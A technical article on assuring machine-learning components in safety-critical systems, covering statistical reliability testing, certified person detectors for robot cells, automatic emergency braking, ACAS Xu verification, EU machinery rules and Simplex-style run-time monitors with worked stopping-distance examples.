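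Testing without a fatal crash is the most favourable case, since even a safe fleet would eventually have one. If the fleet's death rate matched that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with a reasonable chance of demonstrating it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for a fleet of 100 cars. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen by more than a third by 2013.

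A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but it would already be exposing the public to the risk it was meant to measure. Kalra and Paddock's objection therefore applies to testing before release. Changing the software during those weeks would also weaken the result.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so about a million crash-free miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whether or not a person is driving.

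Crash counts can support a claim about deaths if a driverless car's crashes are no more severe on average than a human driver's. They could be more severe if the car rarely bumps into other vehicles but occasionally hits a pedestrian it failed to recognise. Crash counts are a good early warning, but engineers would need separate evidence on severity before using them to support a claim about deaths. The later comparison with human drivers covers the crash records that driverless fleets have built up.

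### Other evidence and what it assumes

The Bayesian calculation lets engineers include evidence from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini represent prior belief by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of t more failure-free hours is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ. When a is 1, b has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free testing. In that case, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants an even chance of a million more must start with a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours. The engineer needs to justify that belief, because it provides almost all the confidence.

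A developer's record is a weak source of such a belief. If ten earlier projects all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. This also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of similarity. Using an earlier version of the same network as the source assumes that retraining did no damage, which is what needs to be shown. Winther and Fredriksen expect bootstrapping, in which a period of safe operation justifies a somewhat longer one, to ease the problem only partly.

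A more detailed approach divides the possible inputs into small cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate the probability λ that a classifier gets a random input wrong as

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in operation falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell. Engineers estimate Opᵢ from operational data and λᵢ by running the classifier on many random inputs from the cell. When the mix of inputs changes, they can update Opᵢ without retesting the cells. They can also count only dangerous errors, such as labeling a red traffic light green.

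The model assumes that each cell is so small that all inputs in it have the same correct label, and that the data reflect operation. Dong and colleagues concede that the second assumption may not hold, because developers usually balance training data across categories. Many cells contain no labelled example. For these, the model takes the label from a vote among the classifier's own predictions, which assumes that the classifier does better than guessing in every cell.

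That last assumption is a serious weakness for safety. If a detector misses crouching people throughout a cell, the vote will produce the wrong label and the cell will count as error-free. In a small example with 62,500 cells, the model's estimate of the error probability was 0.0049, with an upper bound barely higher, although the classifier mislabelled 1.8 percent of its test data. The test data may have had a different mix of inputs, but the voting could also explain part of the gap. For camera images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a smaller set of features and sample a limited number of cells.

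Simulation, one of the alternatives Kalra and Paddock list, can produce millions of entries overnight. Simulated entries support a claim about real ones only if the detector behaves the same way on both. Suppose that on one real entry in 1,000 the detector misses a person it would find in the simulated version. No number of simulated runs could then support a claim that the real miss rate is below 0.001. Without some other reason to trust the simulator, engineers would need 2,995 matched pairs of real and simulated entries to rule out a gap of that size, and those pairs would already include enough real entries for the real test. Simulation is more useful for finding failures and for trying situations too rare or dangerous to stage.

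Formal verification tries to prove, rather than estimate from samples, that no change to an image's pixels within a small range would change the network's answer. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, and Dong and colleagues suggest using it to estimate the error in a cell. But the regions engineers can prove safe are usually smaller than the cells, and Winther and Fredriksen consider verifying networks with many parameters impractical. The proof also assumes that the answer for the original image was right and that real variation stays within the small range. A person who crouches changes the image far more than that. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, where a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which can differ from the real ones.

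### What to measure in each role

For a standalone safety function, engineers have to measure the fraction of demands on which the learned component fails. They should count failures per entry rather than per frame, and test the exact version they will install, both in the expected mix of situations and in each scenario that matters. The measured fraction must fit within the part of the risk budget that remains after allowing for failures of the sensors, the controller and the brakes.

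For a contained component such as the detector behind the scanner, engineers measure how often the scanner fails on demand and how often the detector triggers the scanner. The detector's error rate then matters mainly for productivity.

The detector's reliability matters for safety again when the scanner provides only partial containment. Showing that the detector catches nine in ten of the people the scanner misses takes just 29 trials without a failure, but each trial must be an entry that the scanner missed. If the scanner misses one entry in 100, collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 entries, almost as many as directly testing the scanner and detector together to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Engineers could instead switch the scanner off and run 29 ordinary entries, but the result holds for the people the scanner misses only if the conditions that defeat the scanner do not also make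 the detector worse.

To show that a component makes fewer errors than the operator it replaces, engineers have to measure both error rates. Suppose the worker at the window wrongly restarts the robot once in 1,000 restarts. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a detector is 20 percent better takes about 124,000 restarts if it really is that much better, compared with 2,995 failure-free restarts to show that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The worker's rate is also an estimate, so the comparison needs even more restarts. Engineers also have to count every kind of harm that follows a restart, because counting only the people the detector misses would leave out the leaking hose that the worker would have noticed.

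## Machine learning as a standalone safety function

In the version of the robot cell without a laser scanner, a single chain of devices prevents the injury. A camera records an image, a neural network checks it for people, a controller cuts power to the motors if the network detects someone, and the brakes stop the arm. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes the ongoing development of such a function at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. In the paper's factory hall, workers and driverless transport vehicles share the floor with a fixed robot arm. The arm has to stop for a person but may keep working next to a vehicle, because a collision between two machines would not hurt anyone. A light barrier would stop the arm for both, and avoiding the unnecessary stops is the main commercial reason for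 using a learned detector.

### From image to stop

A person keeps moving while the system detects them and stops the arm. Suppose the camera records 30 images a second, so the wait for the next image is up to 33 milliseconds. Detection takes 120 milliseconds, the upper limit that LUIS Technology, a German maker of vehicle cameras, gives for its AI camera. The controller takes another 20 milliseconds and the arm takes 400 to stop, for a total of 573. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms at up to 2 metres per second. In 573 milliseconds, a walker covers 0.92 metres and a hand 1.15 metres. The detector therefore has to find people before they are within about 1.2 metres of the arm's reach, or the approach counts as missed.

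At ten approaches an hour, a detector that misses one approach in 1,000 misses one every 100 hours, or every two and a half weeks on a single shift. If the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper bound of SIL 2, the probability of a miss must stay below 10⁻⁷ per approach. The detector would have to miss 10,000 times less often, and by the 3/p rule engineers would need 30 million approaches without a miss to show that it does.

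Engineers disagree about whether every missed approach should count as a dangerous failure, as it does in this calculation. In one of the designs in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) treat a wrong output like the failure of a component, but they point out that ISO 21448, the automotive standard for harm without malfunction, treats it as a performance limitation. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, leaves faults in the hardware and code to the functional safety standards and deals with weaknesses of the trained model under ISO 21448, which requires its own numerical acceptance criteria.

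What a SIL means depends on whether missed detections count as failures. If they don't, a camera can be rated at 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour based on its electronics alone, even if its network misses someone every 100 hours. Separating the two kinds of failure is sensible for design, but the risk calculation has to include both because either can lead to the arm hitting a worker. BSI's edition of IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people, takes its performance classes from the functional safety standards but emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026) lists a draft that would turn the specification into a European standard.

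### Why more frames help less than expected

A person walking towards the arm appears in many frames, which should give the detector many chances to find them. Suppose the detector misses a person in one frame in ten, and the controller stops the arm as soon as the detector finds someone in any frame. If misses were independent between frames, the probability of missing the person in seven consecutive frames would be 0.1⁷, or 10⁻⁷, which is the target. Seven frames take less than a quarter of a second.

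But successive frames are not independent here, just as they are not independent as test trials. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is by someone the detector cannot recognise, such as a worker bent over a trolley in overalls the colour of the floor. The detector misses this worker in every frame, so the overall probability of a miss stays at about 0.001 however many frames the controller uses.

Burton therefore suggests that requirements can limit the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate. In the robot cell, if the detector's zone begins 2 metres from the arm's reach, a walker takes half a second to cover the 0.8 metres to the last point where detection is useful. The camera records 15 frames in that time, so the detector may miss at most 14 in a row.

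Designers also use several frames for the opposite purpose, to avoid false stops. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly reports a person in one frame in 10,000 causes about 11 false stops an hour. If the controller waited for three positive frames in a row and the errors were independent, the rate would fall to one false stop in about nine million hours. Here too the errors are not independent, because a jacket on a hook looks the same in every frame. The two extra frames also delay the stop by 67 milliseconds, during which the walker gets 11 centimetres closer.

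### Misses against spurious trips

The network gives each frame a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which the arm stops. A lower threshold catches more half-hidden people, but it also makes the arm stop more often for jackets mistaken for people. Only a better network, better lighting or a tidier scene reduces both missed people and false stops.

A single accuracy figure does not show where the designer set this balance. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a face-recognition system built to control access to a hazardous area. It treats wrongly admitting someone as the critical failure and wrongly refusing an authorised worker as a usability problem. The best version was right 97 percent of the time under controlled conditions,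 but that figure would be the same whether the errors were all dangerous admissions or all inconvenient refusals.

False stops can become dangerous, though. Three an hour, each with a 30-second restart, take up 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and someone will look for a way to bypass the detector. If the bypass is on for five minutes per shift, the arm is unprotected for about 1 percent of the time. If approaches are spread evenly over the shift, the chain then misses about one in 100, ten times as many as the detector misses by itself. The real miss rate is probably higher, because workers tend to switch on a bypass when they are about to go near the machine. A specification for a standalone detector therefore needs a limit on false stops, and engineers should check whether operators work around the device.

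### The safety argument

The argument that the robot cell is safe enough has five premises:

1. Engineers know the hazard and how often people approach the arm.
2. They can state how reliably the detector must find people, and measure whether it does.
3. The training and test data cover the operating domain.
4. The hardware and code run the network as intended.
5. Nobody changes the network without repeating the checks.

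If all five are true and the measured miss rate is low enough, the arm will injure people no more often than is considered tolerable at the site.

**Demand rate.** Engineers usually estimate the number of approaches before the detector is installed, but installing it changes that number. People might enter a fenced cell by mistake once every two years. The detector allows the site to remove the fence, and ten approaches an hour around the clock would total about 175,000 over the same period, so experience with the fenced cell does not predict the new rate. Engineers can count approaches after installation, set the limit for the busiest hour, and reopen the safety argument if the count exceeds it. The count has to come from another source, such as people who review samples of the video, because the detector cannot count the people it misses.

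Kurzidem and colleagues start from the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network from this at the outset, because nobody can specify exactly what a person looks like. Burton would replace "detect a pedestrian" with a measurable requirement that specifies which features define a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many consecutive errors it may make.

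Engineers can avoid part of the problem by measuring whether the arm stopped in time, which does not require defining a person. Measuring a very small miss rate is harder. TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, acknowledges that few established procedures produce AI test results statistically valid enough for certification, and has partnered with the software company QuantPi to provide such evidence. The objection holds at ten approaches an hour, because no realistic test can confirm a miss rate as low as 10⁻⁷. The site would have to slow the arm until contact is harmless, or keep most people out. At one approach every two years, a miss rate of one in 100, which engineers can test for, would mean one unprotected approach in 200 years.

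Kurzidem and colleagues describe their operating domain in three groups: the environment, such as dust and lighting; moving elements, such as people, vehicles and carried objects; and the scenery, including backgrounds and anything that could hide a person. Each entry has limits and assumptions. The list can contain only conditions that someone thought of, and Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise how often each input occurs in a complex domain. The list might leave out a running worker, for instance. At 3 metres per second, the worker covers 1.7 metres while the chain reacts, so a detection at 1.2 metres comes too late.

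A factory can address this better than a carmaker can, because it can change the work area to fit the list. It can keep the lighting constant, admit only trained workers and forbid running. People will still run when the fire alarm sounds, so the site could connect the alarm to the robot's stop circuit. Kurzidem and colleagues also extend the list whenever testing reveals a condition that affects the network.

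**Sound hardware and code.** The rest of the argument depends on this premise, although a sound computer can still run a bad network. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last image of an empty cell, the network classifies every image correctly, but the arm keeps moving when someone enters. LUIS Technology uses a separate safety controller to check the video pipeline and the AI in real time, and its camera also detects dirt on the lens. Such checks can show that the images are fresh and the processor is working, but not that the network has overlooked someone.

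**Controlled updates.** Any retraining requires revalidating the whole system, as Morikawa and Matsubara also stress, and this gives a manufacturer a reason to put off repairs. If a site introduces green overalls and the detector often misses people who wear them, a new network may be months away. The site can restrict the operation the same day by withdrawing the overalls or slowing the arm. The manufacturer can then retrain the network and repeat the tests without pressure to release it early.

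### How AMLAS organises the evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for turning such premises into a documented safety case. The method, from the University of York, mainly covers networks trained on labelled data before use. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

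| AMLAS stage | What engineers could produce for the robot cell | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | The requirement that the detector find people in time for the arm to stop | Links the hazard to the detector |
| Safety requirements | Limits on misses, successive misses and errors of position | Measurable detection |
| Data management | A specification of the images, the images and a check that they meet it | Coverage of the domain |
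| Model learning | The trained network, with a record of design choices and tests | Measurable detection |
| Model verification | Results of tests against the limits | Measurable detection |
| Model deployment | Tests of the network on the actual camera and controller | Sound hardware and code |

Translating the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network is the most delicate step. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the network, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The rule is easy to test, but it applies only when the network draws a box, so engineers need a separate limit for pedestrians the network misses.

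The demand rate and the tolerable risk come from the safety analysis of the whole system, not from AMLAS, and the AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements passed to the network are correct. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to set a less strict requirement for the network where other, non-learned components provide redundancy. A standalone function has no such components, so the network must meet the full requirement. Following the method does not make that requirement achievable. A team could complete all six stages for a detector that misses one approach in 1,000, and a sound safety case would then show that the detector is not good enough for the open cell.

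The process has no separate stage for updates. It is iterative, and a new network would have to repeat at least learning, verification and deployment.

### Person detectors with certificates

NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta, is the clearest example of a certified learned detector. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), it is the first sensor of its kind in the world to be certified for SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. When it detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, keep it from starting or warn the operator. Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering weekly, reports that TÜV issued the certificate and that the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an orange zone and stop it when someone enters a red one. The weekly presents the sensor as a replacement for fences, and in that role it is a standalone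 safety function.

Invanta's founder told Easy Engineering that its system consists of a camera, a computing unit with a neural network and an electronic module that communicates with the machine. Established methods can assess the camera, the computing hardware and the module. Invanta's announcement does not state how much the certificate relies on these parts, what miss rate the assessors accepted or how often they assumed people would approach.

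Those figures matter because SIL 1 limits dangerous failures per hour when demands are frequent, but the probability of failure per demand when they are rare. At ten approaches an hour, the upper limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour allows one miss in a million approaches, if misses count as dangerous failures. At less than one approach a year, the per-demand limit allows almost one miss in ten. The permitted miss rates of two SIL 1 detectors can therefore differ by a factor of 100,000, so a buyer has to ask which limit the assessment used.

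Other certified sensors reach higher levels without having to recognise people. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes an ultrasonic sensor with SIL 2 and Performance Level d, a roughly equivalent grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849. Sonair puts the sensor's probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for this sensor has separate entries for design rigour, hardware failure rates and type of protective device, so a low hardware failure rate need not be taken as evidence of good detection. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports Performance Level c, one grade lower, for a camera from the German company Sick. The camera uses the travel time of light to monitor a three-dimensional protective field.

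Advertising can obscure this difference. Mantis Robotics (2026) credits "Physical AI" for a robot arm that works without a fence, and all its safety functions have Performance Level d. The company describes the detection as range-based and does not claim it is learned, so the arm is not evidence that an assessor has accepted a learned detector at that level.

Some certificates for learned detectors are based on measured detection rates. MarineLink's *Zelim's ZOE Man-Overboard Detection System Becomes First Fully Certified Solution* (2026) reports that Lloyd's Register certified a camera system that alerts a ship's crew when someone falls into the sea. During a 90-day trial on a cruise ship, the system detected 97 percent of simulated falls, more than ISO 21195 requires. A buyer can judge the network better from this rate than from a SIL, although the average could hide poor results at night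 or in rough seas. The buyer would still learn little about how often the electronics fail.

Some certificates cover something other than a safety level or a detection rate. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* announces a certificate under German test principles for cameras on construction machines, but does not name a SIL. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety, for the management processes of a development centre at the carmaker Dongfeng, not for any particular network.

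Established suppliers of safety equipment are more cautious than Invanta. In Computer&Automation's *Industrial AI at SPS*, the German manufacturer Pilz objects that AI is still a black box, whereas engineers must be able to justify every reaction of a safety system. B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reports that Sick and the chip maker Nvidia are still evaluating how AI could be used in machine safety.

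### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Many systems use learned classifiers to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. The driver is the first protection, but if the driver fails to react, only the braking system can still prevent the crash.

Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking have years of crash data behind them, unlike person detectors in factories. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes of American cars with and without these systems. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50 percent less often, and cars with only a warning did so 27 percent less often. Many of the systems relied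 on radar or lasers, so the result is stronger evidence for automatic braking in general than for learned detection.

In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, or while the car was turning. The average reduction therefore includes conditions in which the function may have no effect.

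If half of the crashes still happen, the function is far from SIL 1, which allows at most one failure in ten demands. The comparison is rough, because some crashes are physically unavoidable and braking makes others less severe. But nobody would accept such a failure rate in a shutdown valve, so the case for automatic braking rests on its benefit to cars that had no such protection before. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one contributor expected that engineers might one day have to defend not using AI that could have prevented an accident.

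The benefit of automatic braking has to outweigh the harm from false braking, which is more serious on a motorway than in a robot cell. Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars in the United States in 2019 because their software could brake for obstacles that were not there. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 in 2021 after an update caused false warnings and braking. In its recall report, Tesla traced the problem to a lost connection between two chips, which made the neural networks run irregularly and produced wrong speeds for other vehicles. A fault in the surrounding software can therefore make a network's output dangerous even if what the network has learned stays the same.

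### ACAS Xu and verification against a known answer

Formal verification of learned functions has gone furthest with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the position and speed of another aircraft to choose between no alert and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Before any neural network was trained, its designers had fully defined its correct behaviour by calculating the best advice for a fine grid of situations and storing the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many avionics computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

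The table serves as the written requirement that a learned component normally lacks. Engineers can compare the networks with it at every grid point, but the aircraft will mostly be between those points, where the comparison proves nothing. Katz and colleagues used a mathematical solver to check the networks there as well. Each network has 300 internal nodes, and every node outputs either its input or zero. Once one of these two options is fixed for each node, the network becomes a linear formula, and the solver can determine whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Testing all 2³⁰⁰ combinations is impossible, so the solver tries both options for a node only when it has to.

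The solver checked properties such as how the networks score "no alert" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It proved some properties for every input in the range, ran out of time on others, and for some found an input that violated the property. Such a counterexample gives engineers a precise situation to correct.

Such a proof depends on a correct table and accurate sensors, and it covers only the properties someone wrote down. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas an aircraft computer rounds its numbers. The larger obstacle to using the method for the robot cell is that nobody can write "a person is near the arm" as a range of pixel values. ACAS Xu's networks take five physical quantities as inputs, so "far away and much slower" is a simple range of numbers. The robot cell also has no table with the right answer for every image.

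### European rules on safety components

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it is sold. The wording favours a narrow reading that excludes such a network, because its behaviour no longer evolves. A requirement that manufacturers consider how the behaviour may evolve after the machine is on the market supports this reading. The regulation's purpose favours a broad reading, under which it is enough that the behaviour evolved during training. The regulation justifies the stricter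 assessment partly by the opacity of self-evolving systems and their dependence on data, and both apply equally to a network that no longer learns.

Whatever the answer, a manufacturer of a frozen person detector would probably need a notified body. The regulation separately lists protective devices that detect people, and their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover the device. Kurzidem and colleagues find no explicit method in current standards for integrating machine learning into safety-critical applications.

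The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. The act originally classified such a component as high-risk if its machine needed third-party assessment. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026, changed this, according to Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. Machinery and its AI safety components no longer fall directly under the act's high-risk requirements, which include rules on training data and quality management. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act.

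Social Europe objects that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent obligations in the meantime. The objection is fair for training data, but the Regulation still requires a notified body for self-evolving components. The article also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. In its example, a forklift fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, but the driver brakes in time. A legislator could conclude that the AI only assists the driver, but the forklift's safety argument would rely on the AI whenever the driver does not react.

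## Machine learning inside limits set by a conventional monitor

If a forklift fails to recognise a worker, something else must stop it, but that does not have to be the driver. Engineers can let a learned controller drive the truck freely while a simple monitor checks how close it is to an accident. When the margin becomes too small, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller, which may only brake. Most of the safety evidence then concerns the monitor and the fallback controller, which engineers can build with conventional methods.

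The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's motion, the height of the ground and a manoeuvre that still worked at that moment, but no information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

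### Simplex, the safety bag and run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is the standard form of this arrangement. Its original purpose was to let engineers safely change control software while a system was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Lui Sha, one of the developers, published a more general version in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

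*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three components. A high-performance controller (the learned controller) normally controls the system and may be complex and adaptive, with no guarantee of safety. A high-assurance controller (the fallback) keeps the system stable and safe, possibly with lower performance. A decision module (the monitor) switches between them.

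Winther and Fredriksen use a broader term, "safety bag", for any architecture that prevents an AI failure from putting the system in a hazardous state. Its monitor can check the AI's commands or their effect on the equipment. A monitor that checks commands may reject one that is better than anything a conventional controller would have chosen. Checking the effect gives the AI more freedom, because the monitor need not intervene until the last possible moment, but this works only if the equipment changes state slowly enough.

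The standards organisation ASTM publishes an aviation standard for this arrangement, F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, while the title of the current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), refers to aircraft systems in general. ASTM offers run-time assurance, which means supervising a function in use, as an alternative or supplement to design-time assurance, which means showing before use that the function is correct. A safety monitor watches a "complex function" and its effect on the aircraft. If the function malfunctions or pushes the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor switches it off and starts a recovery function. Slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), treat a learned component as the complex function.

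The main advantage for machine learning is that engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that a more complex main controller does not make the monitor harder to verify. They still do not think the monitor removes the need for some confidence in the main controller.

Civil aviation practice is stricter. It grades functions from level A, the most critical, to level E, and requires more rigorous development for the more critical levels. A monitor lowers the level required of an AI function, but according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), the function still has to meet at least level C if the monitor and fallback have to meet level A. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues doubt that AI functions can do so, since there is no agreed way to demonstrate the assurance of a learned component.

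### When the monitor has to act

Engineers first define the admissible states, those that satisfy every safety constraint. For a truck and a pedestrian, these are all the states in which the truck is not touching the person. A monitor that intervened only when the truck was about to leave this set would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

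The monitor therefore uses a smaller set, the recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the equipment admissible from then on. *Certified Control* (2021) calls this smaller set the "recovery region" and uses "safe region" for a larger set that excludes unsafe outcomes, whereas Hobbs and colleagues call the smaller set the "safe set". The size of the recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the hazard, so better brakes enlarge it.

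The switching rule has to trigger before the equipment leaves the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, in which engineers shrink the set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between the monitor's checks. The monitor switches to the fallback at the first check that finds the state outside the reduced set.

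Suppose a warehouse truck is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6. The truck takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

where v is the truck's speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and w the walking speed. The truck travels 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and 1.0 metre while braking. This takes 1.3 seconds, during which the person covers 2.08 metres, so the monitor has to act when they are at least 3.68 metres apart.

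The basic distance of 3.68 metres doesn't include measurement margins. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the truck and the person can get 0.36 metres closer between checks. Scanner error adds another 0.10 metres, so the monitor has to act at 4.14 metres. The table shows how much the basic distance depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Distance before margins |
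|---|---|
| None | 3.68 m |
| The truck travels at 1 m/s | 1.83 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 5.50 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking rate | 6.28 m |

The wet floor makes the largest difference because the person keeps walking while the truck takes longer to stop. A monitor set to 4.14 metres would still detect the person on time, but the truck would hit them before it stopped. Engineers therefore have to measure braking on the worst floor with the heaviest load, or have the monitor lower the truck's speed limit when conditions are bad. Visibility can also limit the speed. If a rack hides people until they are 2 metres away, the truck must approach the corner at no more than about 1.1 metres per second, even without margins.

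*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee also requires the monitor and the fallback controller to run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with a neural network that occasionally uses all the processor time, the truck may travel further between checks than the margin allows.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while there is still a safety margin and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

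dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all.

Suppose the truck is approaching a stationary rack and has to stop half a metre from it. Let h be the distance remaining to the stopping point. Since h shrinks at the truck's speed, v, the rule becomes v ≤ αh. With α set to 0.5 per second, the truck may travel at up to 2 metres per second when h is 4 metres and up to 1 metre per second when h is 2 metres. If the learned controller commands a speed below the limit, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

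Under this limit, the truck never has to brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. If the engineers set α to 2 to save time, the truck could keep its full speed until h was 1 metre, but would then have to brake at 4 metres per second squared, twice what its brakes can deliver. The formula guarantees safety only if the equipment can always do what it requires. The guarantee also depends on a model of the equipment, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid if the real system deviates significantly from that model.

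In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback controller is safe. For the truck, software could test before each command whether a complete braking plan would still work afterwards. If not, the truck would carry out the last plan that had passed the test. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the check, which needs accurate positions and a correct model of how the aircraft move.

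### Three claims and two upgrades

Winther and Fredriksen apply the safety bag to a plant that already has a conventional controller. If there is no separate safety function, they require engineers to support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system is outside its defined bounds and hands over before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The existing controller avoids an unsafe state once it has control.
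3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the existing controller to fail.

For the truck, the monitor must act at 4.14 metres, the brakes must slow it at 2 metres per second squared, and a fault in the network must not be able to block the brake command. Winther and Fredriksen consider preventing such a blockage a familiar but not trivial problem. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could meet a similar condition by isolating the monitor from the AI.

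Even if the existing controller has run the plant for years without trouble, that record of normal operation is weak evidence for the second claim. After the upgrade, the controller takes over only when the AI has brought the plant close to a limit, so engineers have to test it starting from those states.

In the other upgrade, the plant also has an independent safety function, such as the shutdown valve on the pressure vessel.

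| | With an independent safety function | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| What prevents the accident | The safety function | The monitor and the existing controller |
| Main purpose of the monitor | To avoid unnecessary shutdowns | To keep the plant safe and running |
| Main safety evidence | The AI and the monitor do not interfere with the safety function | All three claims |
| If the monitor acts too late | The safety function acts | Nothing else prevents the accident |

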